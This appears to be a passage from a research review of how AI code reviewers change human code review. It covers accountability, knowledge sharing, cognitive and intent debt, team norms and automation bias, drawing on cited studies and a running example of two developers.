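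- *Professional integrity* is a commitment to doing the work properly even when nobody enforces it. One engineer said that senior management only wants results and would never ask whether her code was clean, but that she keeps it clean for the developers who come after her.
- *Pride in code quality* is the satisfaction of having written something good.
- *Professional reputation* is the respect that good work earns from others. One engineer cares more about her professional image than her salary, because she expects the salary to follow.

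To see how these drivers work in a group, the researchers then ran four two-hour sessions in February 2024 with 23 people recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. In the first hour, participants played assigned roles and discussed code that the researchers had written. The scenarios covered junior developers reviewing a senior's code, reviews that outsiders could read, reviews across teams, and technically complex code. In the second hour, participants discussed GPT-4's reviews of Python code that 18 of them had written and submitted.

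Alami, Jensen and Ernst derived a five-stage process from the interviews and the first hour. To illustrate it with Priya's PR, she first writes her fix and feels individually accountable for it. She then submits it for peer review. When Tomas points out that she has duplicated an existing function, she regulates her reaction, setting aside some of her pride so that she can use the comment. The fourth stage is social validation, in which both show what they know and look for recognition, Priya by revising the code well and Tomas by having spotted something she missed. The process ends in collective accountability, where both feel answerable for the code. One participant said that if he approves a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

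The belief that approval makes a reviewer answerable is the best-supported part of this account. It came up in the group sessions and in an earlier interview, where an engineer said that seniors who pass faulty code share the blame. The evidence for a gradual transition is weaker. One argument is that people said "I" in the interviews and "we" in the groups. But these were different people, and anyone is more likely to say "I" when an interviewer asks about their own work. Another argument is that most participants named pride as a driver in a questionnaire before the session and then played it down in the discussion. When asked why, they said they were making room for agreement. They may also have wanted to avoid sounding vain in front of strangers.

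In the second hour, the participants described four ways in which GPT-4 disrupted the process.

The first was a lack of reciprocity. A participant who imagined a language model reviewing her code said she would be the only person responsible, since nobody could blame the model. The second was the absence of human interaction, which another participant said would make him feel more accountable.

The third was the absence of social validation. One participant expected less accountability because "there is no reputation in the game", and another said that praise from a machine would not give him the same joy. In the project on criticism, an engineer found ChatGPT's review more complete but the human one more heartwarming, because somebody had taken the time to read and understand her code.

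Alami and colleagues explain this loss with a theory of engagement at work by the organisational psychologist William Kahn. Kahn argued that people put more of themselves into a role if they find it meaningful, feel safe in it and have the energy for it. In his theory, a role is meaningful if people feel they get something back for what they put in. In peer review, authors put in emotional effort and get back better code, learning and recognition. Alami and colleagues add that authors also protect their sense of competence while someone judges their work. With an AI reviewer, an author can make the same edits, but nobody recognises the effort, and it becomes less clear what it means to review or be reviewed. The researchers used Kahn's theory to explain the interviews and did not measure how meaningful anyone found their work, so it is still unknown whether AI review makes the job feel emptier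 over months or years.

The fourth disruption was low trust. Participants often admitted that GPT-4's comments were good, and one was pleased to get comments on security issues he might not have thought of. But they complained that the model had no access to the rest of the codebase, and one said he might not act on its suggestions unless they concerned a very big issue.

Low trust is the disruption most likely to have changed since early 2024. AI reviewers can now read a whole codebase, and in the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, while 4% thought it had made it worse. These respondents were using AI to review, not receiving its comments, but their answers suggest much more confidence than the focus groups had. Low trust may not have been a problem for oversight, since an author who distrusts a comment has a reason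 to check it. A better model would not remove the other three disruptions, because they arise from the absence of a colleague.

### Whether anyone can be accountable to an AI reviewer

Alami, Jensen and Ernst summarise the participants' view as "one cannot be accountable to an LLM", meaning a large language model. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are accountable to an audience that can ask them to explain a decision, judge the explanation, and reward or penalise them.
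2. An AI reviewer cannot reward or penalise an author in a way that the author cares about.
3. So an author is not accountable to an AI reviewer.
4. Accountability becomes collective when the reviewer also has something to lose by approving bad code.
5. An AI reviewer has nothing to lose.
6. So if only an AI reviews a change, the author alone is accountable for it.

The idea that accountability needs an audience comes from research on organisations. Colleagues can reward someone informally with favours or public praise, and penalise them by thinking less of them or leaving them out of future conversations. But the interviews do not fit this definition perfectly. The engineer who keeps her code clean although no manager would ask her to is answering to herself, or to future colleagues she may never meet. Personal standards, integrity and pride can motivate people without an audience, and only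 reputation clearly needs one. An author who reads an AI comment alone can still feel obliged to fix the problem, but without the added pressure of knowing that someone will think less of her if she doesn't.

AI reviewers can also have power over authors. Some can reject a change, and a company can attach consequences to their findings. If Priya's manager looks at how many AI comments she leaves unresolved, she has a strong reason to deal with them. She is then accountable to the manager, as a driver is accountable to the police and not to the speed camera. AI comments can therefore help people hold one another to account even if nobody is accountable to the AI reviewer.

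Accountability of this kind can have bad effects. Alami, Jensen and Ernst cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people adjust their explanations in advance to suit their audience. An author whose manager counts unresolved comments might change harmless code to clear an AI comment, even though she would have explained to a colleague why the code was fine.

The claim that an AI reviewer has nothing to lose is harder to dispute. Its vendor could lose customers if the product performed badly overall, but this does not make anyone accountable for a particular PR. An engineer who approves a change that takes down the checkout may have to explain it the next morning and will probably remember it.

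The conclusion therefore holds only for changes that no person reviews. If Tomas still has to approve Priya's PR, the AI reviewer's comments don't make him any less accountable for it. But at the company that He and colleagues followed, roughly a third of PRs were going through without human review by the end of the study, so no colleague had taken on a share of the accountability for those changes by reviewing them.

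AI review should be compared with human review as it is actually practiced, even when a human approves the change. Some authors send their PRs to colleagues they expect to be lenient. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people in a rush want an approval rather than a review. Such an approval adds a second person's name to the change, but that person probably doesn't feel accountable for it.

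### Who answers for a comment that AI wrote

An author who dismisses an AI comment may still have to explain why to colleagues who read it. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they had responded to AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing. About half (51%) had endorsed or elaborated on useful comments, 47% had followed up with authors, and only 4% mostly ignored the comments.

These are shares of people, however, so they would include a developer who follows up on only one AI comment in fifty. Most conversations that AI agents start on open-source projects also end with the agent's first comment, so a colleague who opens the thread later may find a warning with no reply and have to check the code to see whether the author dealt with it. A one-line reply from the author, such as "the dates are already in UTC", would give colleagues a reason they could check and dispute.

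Accountability can also move to the person who posts the comment. Many comments that appear under a colleague's name now come from AI. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they use AI for reviewing, and 996 answered. They could choose more than one answer. Of the 996, 46% generate comments and post a selection, 39% edit the comments before posting, 13% post them by hand unedited, and 23% have them posted automatically unedited.

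If Tomas checks an AI comment against the code and posts it in his own words, there is little reason to treat it differently from a comment he thought of himself. Priya can ask him what he meant, and if he turns out to be wrong, she may take his next comment less seriously. The same is true if he replies to an automatic comment to say he agrees and wants the problem fixed before the merge, because he has judged the comment and she can argue with him about it.

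A reviewer who posts AI comments without checking them has his name on them but may be unable to explain them. In that case he lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, the knowledge needed to judge the situation. He may also not regard the comments as his own. One developer told Newman and colleagues that a reviewer can now say "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me", and that the author can reply that they don't know why the AI wrote the code that way. In such an exchange, neither person takes responsibility for the comment or the code. So posting a comment makes someone accountable for it only if colleagues expect that person to defend it.

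The five-stage process begins with an author who already feels accountable for code they wrote, but authors may not feel this way about code that AI wrote. Newman and colleagues found that 49% of respondents now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26% meet them less often. One developer described asking an author about a choice and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that". Such an author has little pride or personal investment in the code, so even a careful human reviewer may end up with most of the accountability. Another developer complained that the responsibility had moved to reviewers.

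AI-written code also makes an author's reputation a less reliable guide to how closely their work needs review. A developer in the same study said that reviewers used to be less rigorous with authors who usually wrote working code, but now have to scrutinize every PR as they would an intern's because they can't tell how much attention the author paid to it. If colleagues stop treating good code as evidence of a good engineer, engineers have less to gain from showing them good code, whether or not an AI also reviews it.

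Reputation may come to depend more on how people behave during review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about PRs written largely by AI. Respondents did not reject such PRs on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence of testing beyond the automated checks, a responsive author, and an identifiable person to look after the code after it merges. With newcomers, they cared more about visible participation in the current review than about profile reputation.

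Rahman and colleagues describe review as an implicit social contract, in which authors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give them scarce attention in return. They studied AI-written code, not comments, but the same reasoning applies to comments because each one takes up some of the author's attention. An author who spends half an hour on an AI comment could reasonably expect a named person to discuss it if it makes no sense. Many projects already require human involvement in contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 74% of those 118 required it.

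Authors also seem to still care what reviewers think. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they see authors fail to address their comments less often than before AI-assisted programming, and 24% said they see it more often. For authors who seem not to respect the reviewer's time, the figures were 31% and 22%. Both problems would probably have become more common if accountability to colleagues had collapsed. However, some authors may be passing the comments to an AI agent, which makes it easy to address all of them without feeling answerable for the result. Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers, some of whom were frustrated with authors who acted as go-betweens for their agents. The survey did not directly test whether author and reviewer still feel jointly answerable for a change, so the central claim about collective accountability still rests mainly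 on the interviews and focus groups of 2023 to 2025.

### When a less personal critic is better

People do not always treat one another well in code review, which weakens the case for keeping them in it. Alami, Jensen and Ernst cite a 2018 study by German and colleagues, who found that a sense of unfairness was widespread among developers, especially authors. They also cite work by Egelman and colleagues on interpersonal conflict in code review at Google. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Terrell and colleagues, who found that PR acceptance differed with the contributor's status and with whether others could identify their gender. Authors who expect hostility or prejudice may dread review because it involves social validation.

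Some of the engineers Alami and Ernst interviewed would happily have replaced particular reviewers with ChatGPT. One would not mind replacing colleagues because he or she found ChatGPT polite and never picky. Another would have replaced both of his reviewers, but would still want a person to look at his code after ChatGPT had checked it. Alami and Ernst also mention a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic workers preferred language models because they offered clear, structured answers and privacy, while asking other people carried an emotional risk.

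One engineer described AI criticism as unbiased but was judging from its tone, and a polite reviewer can still be unfair. Neither interview project tested whether the model treated different authors' code alike. Alami and colleagues suggest using AI to soften the wording of human comments, which could improve the tone of review without replacing the human reviewer.

An impersonal reviewer such as an AI seems most useful for problems that need no negotiation. If Priya has left out a check for a missing value, she gains little from hearing it from Tomas, and she may prefer to fix it before he sees it. But a dispute about where the shop should convert its dates needs someone who knows what the team wants and is willing to argue about it. There, an author who dreads the picky reviewer may need a better-behaved colleague more than an AI.

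An author's calm response to review comments is also hard to interpret. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% of respondents agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. The respondents were reviewers judging other people's feelings, and more than half took neither side. Interviewees suggested that criticism may be easier to hear when reviewers use AI, because it no longer seems to come from a person. They also suggested that authors may feel less ownership of code that an AI wrote for them, and so care less about criticism of it. A reviewer can check which explanation applies by asking the author to explain the change.

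## Teaching, shared understanding of the code and team norms

When a reviewer asks an author to explain a change, both usually learn more about the code. Some companies introduced review largely for this reason. *Modern Code Review* reports that, according to one of Google's first employees, the main aim there was to make developers write code that others could understand, and finding bugs mattered less. Review would also ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code, making the knowledge more likely to stay in the company.

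### How knowledge travels through review

As with Priya's PR, authors can learn from the comments, reviewers from reading the code, and other colleagues from the thread.

Google's logs offer some evidence that authors and reviewers learn from code review. Developers in their first year at the company typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, possibly because authors learn from comments and need fewer later. But reviewers may just be less strict with people they have come to trust. Developers had also seen many more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the rest, though opening a file doesn't guarantee understanding it.

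Caulo, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Transfer in Modern Code Review*, tested more directly whether developers learn from review comments. They followed 728 developers who had joined GitHub in 2015 and counted how many of each developer's earlier PRs peers had commented on, 32,062 in total. If developers learn from comments, those with more reviewed PRs should get more PRs accepted, wait less, receive fewer recommendations and have friendlier discussions. The researchers could not detect such an improvement. They warn that their measures may be at fault, and developers who improve may also take on harder changes, which would hide their progress. The belief that human comments make people better programmers is therefore still based mostly on what developers report.

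Knowledge can also pass from one review to the next. If Tomas learns about the time-zone problem from Priya's PR on Monday, he can mention it when he reviews another colleague's PR on Wednesday, and that colleague can pass it on. It cannot reach anyone through a PR that closed the Friday before. Dorner and Mendez (2025) simulated this spread in *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network*. They treated each PR as a conversation among its participants, and used four weeks of records from Microsoft, Spotify, Trivago and three open-source projects to calculate whom each person's knowledge could reach.

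At Spotify and Trivago, half of the participants could reach at least 72% of their network, and the best-connected could reach 85%. At Microsoft, half of the about 37,000 participants could reach at least 30% of their network, and the best-connected could reach 26,216 people. The median shortest route between two people was three reviews at Trivago, four at Spotify and nine at Microsoft.

These figures are upper limits, because the simulation assumes that everyone remembers everything and passes it on at every opportunity. *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (Dorner, Mendez and Zabardast, 2024) noted that the actual extent of this spread was not well understood and proposed a way to estimate it.

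Dorner and Mendez left bots out of the network because they define review as a discussion among humans. In their model, a PR that only an AI reviews connects its author to nobody. At the company that He and colleagues followed, that would apply to roughly a third of PRs by the end of the study. The reach of information need not fall by a third, because it can take other routes, but those routes may be longer, and every extra step gives someone a chance to forget the information or not to mention it.

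### When AI writes the comment, answers it, or does both

Priya would learn as much about the billing function from the AI reviewer's comment as she would from Tomas, and probably sooner. An AI reviewer that searches the whole codebase could also point her to code by a team she has never met, which at a company of Microsoft's size might otherwise take a long chain of reviews. But the team that wrote the function does not find out that the checkout now depends on it, as it might if one of its members had written the comment.

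Tomas learns as much about discount codes as before if he still reads all fifteen lines, but he learns about only one line if he just checks whether the AI comment is right. Others following the review may also learn less, because the reasons for a choice tend to come out in the replies, and AI comments often get none.

The losses are different when Tomas writes the comment and an AI answers it. Priya might paste his comment into a coding agent, which changes the code to use the billing function and drafts a polite reply. Tomas has learned from reading the code, but Priya may have learned nothing, and he can't tell because the corrected code looks the same either way. Colleagues who read the thread later may mistake the drafted reply for Priya's own reasoning.

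If an AI writes the comment and another AI resolves it, the code may improve without anyone learning anything. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, asked 100 developers at five companies how they expected review to change over five years. Some raised the possibility of AI in both roles, and one doubted it would work because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Still, 47% of the developers expected to spend more time on review, and 23% expected to spend less. Dorner and colleagues suggest that developers may move from line-by-line scrutiny to validating finished solutions, and caution that this need not mean understanding less.

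Most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed felt that reviews had become less like mentoring, but the answers about understanding the codebase were inconclusive.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two related terms. *Cognitive debt* is the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. *Intent debt* is the lack of a written record of the goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems need to change the software safely.

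Storey's example is a student team that was building a product quickly on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together, which is cognitive debt. They had not written their reasons down either, which is intent debt, so they could not recover that understanding by reading.

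Human review can reduce both kinds of debt. A second person learns how the change works, and the thread may record why the author made it. Storey argues that teams should capture reasons when they make a decision, because they can be impossible to recover later. An AI reviewer may instead reduce technical debt while cognitive debt grows. The team would see its code getting cleaner and have little reason to worry until somebody had to make a difficult change. In Storey's view, asking an AI to document the code does not solve the problem, because it can produce the appearance of understanding without actual understanding.

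Storey lists some signs of cognitive debt, which is not visible in the code itself. Changes have unexpected effects, newcomers take a long time to become useful despite good documentation, and people lose track of who knows what. None of these signs is specific to AI, and Storey acknowledges that developers have always worked with gaps in their understanding, but claims that the gaps now grow faster and are harder to detect. The support for this claim is an argument, related research and one student team's story, rather than a measurement. Students in a hurry could have reached the same dead end without AI.

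### What practitioners think is happening

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to work out the causes behind such claims. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, removed those that were not about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three instances of a language model then labelled each passage, one reading neutrally, one looking for ways AI weakens review, and one looking for ways AI strengthens it. Every label had to include a verbatim quotation. The researchers grouped the 4,838 labels and built a causal theory from them, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

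In much of the theory, AI's effects on the team depend on review depth, the attention a reviewer gives a change. AI increases the amount of code to review, so people skim. Reviewers who skim do not build a mental model of the code, and the team accumulates what Agarwal and colleagues call comprehension debt, which is close to Storey's cognitive debt. This debt makes the next review harder, weakens the team's sense of owning the code, and leaves senior developers with less to pass on. Code written by AI adds to the problem because there may be no author who can say what it was meant to do.

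Some teams let the AI check individual lines of code while people concentrate on architecture. One practitioner wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish". According to the theory, comprehension debt grows under this division of work even if people concentrate hard on the architecture.

Trust affects how well reviewers understand code because it changes how closely they read it. Polished code makes them less sceptical, while seeing an AI give different answers on different runs makes them more sceptical. Careful reviewing builds reviewers' skills, but it also depends on their ability to write code, which may fade if they write less of it and receive only shallow feedback. A team that reviews superficially for a year may therefore be less able to review carefully when it needs to.

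Practitioners disagree most openly about full automation. Some report that AI reviewers catch real defects and security holes that people miss, while others find that the tools comment on style and miss serious faults. Practitioners also disagree about whether review policies slow teams down. Agarwal and colleagues think this depends on the policy, since a team can require human approval for every change or only for risky ones. In the theory, AI makes reviewers more skilled when it assists them, but removes the practice and the exchange with colleagues when it replaces them.

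The researchers stress that their theory is a set of hypotheses. Thousands of people can repeat a worry that none of them has measured, and some of the documents came from companies that sell AI reviewers or may have been written by AI. The researchers' own GitHub data also contradict a simple story of decline. The share of merged agent-written PRs that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for PRs written by people. However, whether agent-written PRs get more or less independent review than others depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. That developer may well catch defects, but if nobody else reads the change, only one person knows how it works.

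### AI feedback as a teacher

An AI reviewer might also teach people things that no colleague has the time or knowledge to explain. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*, Oliveira, Fu and colleagues (2026) added an AI reviewer to the PRs of master's students at the University of Melbourne, who worked in teams of five on software for real clients. The reviewer ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 and GPT-4 in 2024. The researchers gave it a checklist of possible defects as its instructions and designed it to critique the code without supplying corrected code, so that students had to work out the fixes themselves.

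Students valued the tool most for style, documentation and explanations of unfamiliar code. One team used it to understand what a previous team had left behind, a situation where there may be no colleague to ask. In a voluntary survey that 16 students completed, Oliveira and colleagues found that 80% thought the tool had improved their coding skills, but only 53% thought it had improved their logical reasoning. Students also noticed its limits. It told one of them to remove duplicated code, then replied that there was none when asked where the duplication was.

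The evidence that students learned from the tool is weak. The study had no comparison group or skill test, and the reflective reports in which students praised the tool counted towards their grades. After an AI review, 32% of PRs in 2023 and 33% in 2024 received at least one further commit (a saved set of edits), but these figures include any commit, whatever it changed. In the paper's example PR, the quoted AI comments are mostly about missing documentation, while the ten commits that followed include a fix to the login check and work on access tokens.

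Larger trials have measured performance, though on exercises rather than pull requests. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) studied AI feedback in a web development course across three periods, with newer models each time. Students who received the feedback often did better on their next attempts. But on final-project exercises, which came without direct AI feedback, students who had received it earlier in the same part of the course were less likely to succeed.

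The system gave feedback only after incorrect submissions, so students who struggled were more likely to receive it. The two groups also differed on project steps they had begun before anyone in either group had seen any feedback. The study therefore does not establish that the feedback harmed the students who received it, but it does show that success on the next attempt is poor evidence of learning. Similarly, a developer who fixes everything an AI reviewer flags may not have learned from the comments.

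The form of the feedback seems to matter. Mihaylova and colleagues found that longer messages were associated with worse results on the next attempt, although this may be because harder problems produce longer messages. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) associates AI feedback with faster solutions, slightly more so when the feedback gave less guidance. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal, 2026), a randomised study of 215 students, found that the effect of AI-generated test cases depended critically on whether the tests were valid.

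A team that wants its AI reviewer to teach may have to accept that developers will act on fewer of its comments. Sun and colleagues found that developers act more often on comments that contain code, but a developer who applies a finished fix with one click has less need to understand the problem. One option is to give experienced developers the fix and newcomers only the explanation, with a colleague available to discuss it.

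### How norms form, and what changes when a team writes them down

A team's norms are its shared expectations about good code and about how colleagues give and answer feedback. They often begin with an argument over one PR. Suppose Priya wants to convert dates in the checkout and Tomas wants to convert them in one shared module. They discuss it and settle on the module. A month later, Tomas links to the thread when a third colleague converts dates outside the module, and after a few more cases people use the module without being told. When a colleague who works on sales reports argues that a shop's daily totals must follow local time, the team adds an exception. Through these discussions, people also learn the reason for the norm and where it stops applying.

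An AI reviewer needs a team's norms in writing. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026), a software engineer and former manager, describes trying to extract them from a team's past reviews. Cate had AI models read 4,176 comments and summaries that twelve reviewers had written over about 20 months, and the models turned these into 57 checks. Most were style rules, test requirements or checks that ordinary software could run, but 12 required judgement and would become instructions for an AI reviewer.

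The models then applied the checks to about 500 recent PRs. More than half would have failed at least one check. Neither people nor the team's existing bots had raised 71% of the problems. Individual reviewers had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the PRs they reviewed. In 65 cases, a reviewer had flagged a problem on one PR and let the same problem through on another. The exact figures are uncertain because the models simulated many of the checks instead of running them. Still, the figures suggest that what an author had to fix depended heavily on who reviewed the PR. Written rules would let a newcomer read the team's expectations in advance, and an AI reviewer could apply those rules more consistently.

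Cate also found that reviewers had been enforcing norms the team had not necessarily agreed to. The most frequent architectural comment concerned dependency injection, a way of structuring code so that each component receives the parts it needs instead of creating them. Only six reviewers, half of the total, ever raised it. If an AI reviewer enforced it on every PR, their preference would become a rule for the whole team. Past comments are a biased record of what a team thinks, because reviewers who are happy with some code have no reason to write about it. The models set aside 16 norms that PR authors had disputed and advised against enforcing them mechanically. But this covers only disagreements that somebody put in writing, so it would miss a junior developer who disagreed but complied without saying so.

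Stricter enforcement may not prevent many bugs either. Cate had the models trace 345 of the problems that nobody had raised, and found that a later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for similar code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, too short to show the slower harm from poor structure. A team should still ask what a rule is for before making every author follow it.

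Rules can also spread beyond the people who agreed to them. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports on 15 lessons from reviews that developers had recorded as rules for AI agents, nine of which carried over to another repository, tool or type of task. The sample is tiny, but it shows why written rules are appealing, since one correction can prevent the same mistake in many places. A bad rule can spread just as easily to projects whose developers never heard the original argument. If the team's instructions said only "convert all dates in the shared module", an AI reviewer would flag the sales reports, and their author might break them by following its comment.

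Somebody therefore has to own the text. Google's automated code checks offer a partial model. *Modern Code Review* describes how authors and reviewers could click "Not useful" on a result, and how Google fixed or disabled checks that got many such clicks. A team can't tell from clicks why people dislike a rule, so it also needs somewhere to argue about it. If the instructions are in the repository, anyone can propose a change to them in a PR, and colleagues can debate it like any other change. Recording the reason for each rule, with a link to the discussion, would also reduce intent debt.

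The owner's job is to settle disputes, grant exceptions and delete rules that are no longer useful. An AI reviewer keeps applying a written rule until someone removes it, whereas a norm that people enforce can fade as they stop believing in it or leave the team.

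## How AI comments and heavier workloads change what human reviewers notice

An AI reviewer can apply a team's written rules to every pull request, but a person still has to notice whatever the rules and the AI comments leave out. AI makes this harder because its comments steer the reviewer's attention and the code it writes gives the reviewer more to read.

### Accepting a wrong comment and overlooking a missing one

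*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of mistakes that result from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

Tomas could make either error on Priya's PR. If the AI reviewer wrongly claims that the database stores local times, and Tomas tells Priya to remove a necessary conversion because of it, he makes an error of commission. If the AI comment is correct, he might check it carefully but not read the other fourteen lines. He then makes an error of omission if he approves the PR and one of those lines rejects codes on their last valid day. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis says that reviewers may, for example, wrongly accept a duplicated routine or fail to notice a missing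 error handler or test.

Errors of omission are harder to catch afterwards than wrong comments, because the thread contains nothing for Priya or another colleague to dispute. Most developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues check whether AI comments are valid, which protects them against errors of commission but doesn't help them find problems the AI missed.

A reviewer who accepts a wrong AI comment does not necessarily show automation bias, since they might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure proposed by Goddard and colleagues, which counts only cases where a person first judges correctly and then changes their answer to follow wrong advice. Ordinary code review usually leaves no record of such cases, because reviewers rarely write down what they think before they read the AI comments.

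Effort seems to strongly affect whether people correct AI mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a comment about a missing value in seconds, but checking a claim about how three services interact may require most of the analysis that the AI was supposed to save.

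Evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the effect depends on the task. Busy reviewers may therefore miss more problems simply because they have less time to look, even if they trust the AI no more than before.

### What reviewers did when they started from an AI review

The most direct evidence on code review comes from a controlled experiment. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. These included logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that did not match the code. Most made the code harder to maintain rather than causing wrong results. The researchers then analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience.

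The reviews were split equally into three groups. In the first, developers worked without AI. In the second, they started from a review written by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers it was automatic. They used it to represent a future AI reviewer that finds everything important.

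| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from the GPT-4 review reported more issues than developers without AI, but no more of the planted problems. GPT-4 had found 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added very few. They did keep looking, since their final reviews contained about five issues that GPT-4 had not raised. But they mostly commented on the places GPT-4 had pointed to, while developers without AI spread their comments over more of the code and differed more from one another.

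On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. This is weak evidence of gullibility, because many of the issues were valid but minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted problems 2.2 on average and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. GPT-4 missed serious problems, including a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The experiment included no reviews with deliberately wrong comments, so it is much more informative about errors of omission than errors of commission.

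The AI reviews, even the complete one, did not save time either. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that AI slowed people down. Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of time savings to the work of reading, understanding and checking the comments. Checking AI output also took up reviewers' time in a late 2024 trial at Meta, which *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes. Meta's tool turned reviewers' comments into suggested code, and reviews took longer when reviewers saw these suggestions, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions on the reviewer's screen. The reviewers who checked the suggestions were not relying on AI blindly, but they had less time for other code.

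The experiment had only 24 reviews in each group, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. The estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but with a wide margin of error. If a developer would find a problem half the time without AI, the result is compatible with finding it anywhere from about one third to two thirds of the time with the GPT-4 review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* summarises the experiment as showing that a prior AI review is "counterproductive", which is too strong because developers found as many planted problems with the GPT-4 review as without it.

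GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers gave it a one-sentence prompt. Current AI reviewers search the codebase and try to verify their findings, so they would probably give reviewers more than 42% of the problems at the start. The results for the complete review depend less on the model, because the researchers supplied that review's findings. It is not yet known whether an AI review still narrows reviewers' attention once they know the tool's weaknesses, and Tufano and colleagues call for replications and longer case studies.

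Later experiments have examined related questions but have not repeated this design. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker to follow people reviewing four pull requests. Humans wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants. The labels led people to spend more time on the code but did not change how thoroughly they inspected it. This is evidence against the idea that people review less carefully as soon as they see an AI label. However, each session lasted an hour, so the study cannot show what happens after months of such reviews.

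In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They tested the code and looked at what it produced, but none of them ran the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. Confidence also barely differed between the groups in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have looked carefully enough.

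Comments from people can steer attention too. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code, some after seeing existing review comments. The comments helped people find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. So an AI comment about time zones might prompt Tomas to look for other date errors but also make him less likely to notice a security hole.

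### How a person and an AI can find less than the person alone

A team might expect that adding an AI reviewer can only increase the number of defects found. Suppose a codebase contains 100 defects, of which a person working alone finds 60 and an AI reviewer finds 50. If their misses are independent, meaning that the person is just as likely to find a defect whether or not the AI found it, the person will find 60% of the 50 that the AI missed, or 30, for a combined total of 80.

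Now suppose that the person concentrates on the AI comments and finds only 30% of what the AI missed. The total falls to 50 + 15 = 65. If the team also ignores 15% of the correct AI comments, perhaps because they arrive among many trivial ones, only 42.5 of the AI's 50 findings count and the total falls to 57.5, less than the person would have found alone.

| | From AI comments | Found by the person among the 50 the AI missed | Total |
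|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 60 |
| Independent misses | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Person finds 30% of what the AI missed | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Team also ignores 15% of correct AI comments | 42.5 | 15 | 57.5 |

The example also shows when the AI reviewer stops helping. If the team acts on every correct comment, the person has to find at least 20% of what the AI missed for the total to reach 60. If the team ignores 15% of the correct comments, the person has to find at least 35%. The example leaves out errors of commission, which would make the result worse because a wrong comment can lead an author to add a defect to working code.

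In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers found about 50% of the planted problems without AI, and GPT-4 found 42%. If the developers and GPT-4 missed problems independently, together they should have found about 71%, but the median was 50%. If the developers kept all of GPT-4's correct findings, they found only about 14% of the problems it missed. The gap is large, though the exact number means little because this rough calculation mixes averages and medians.

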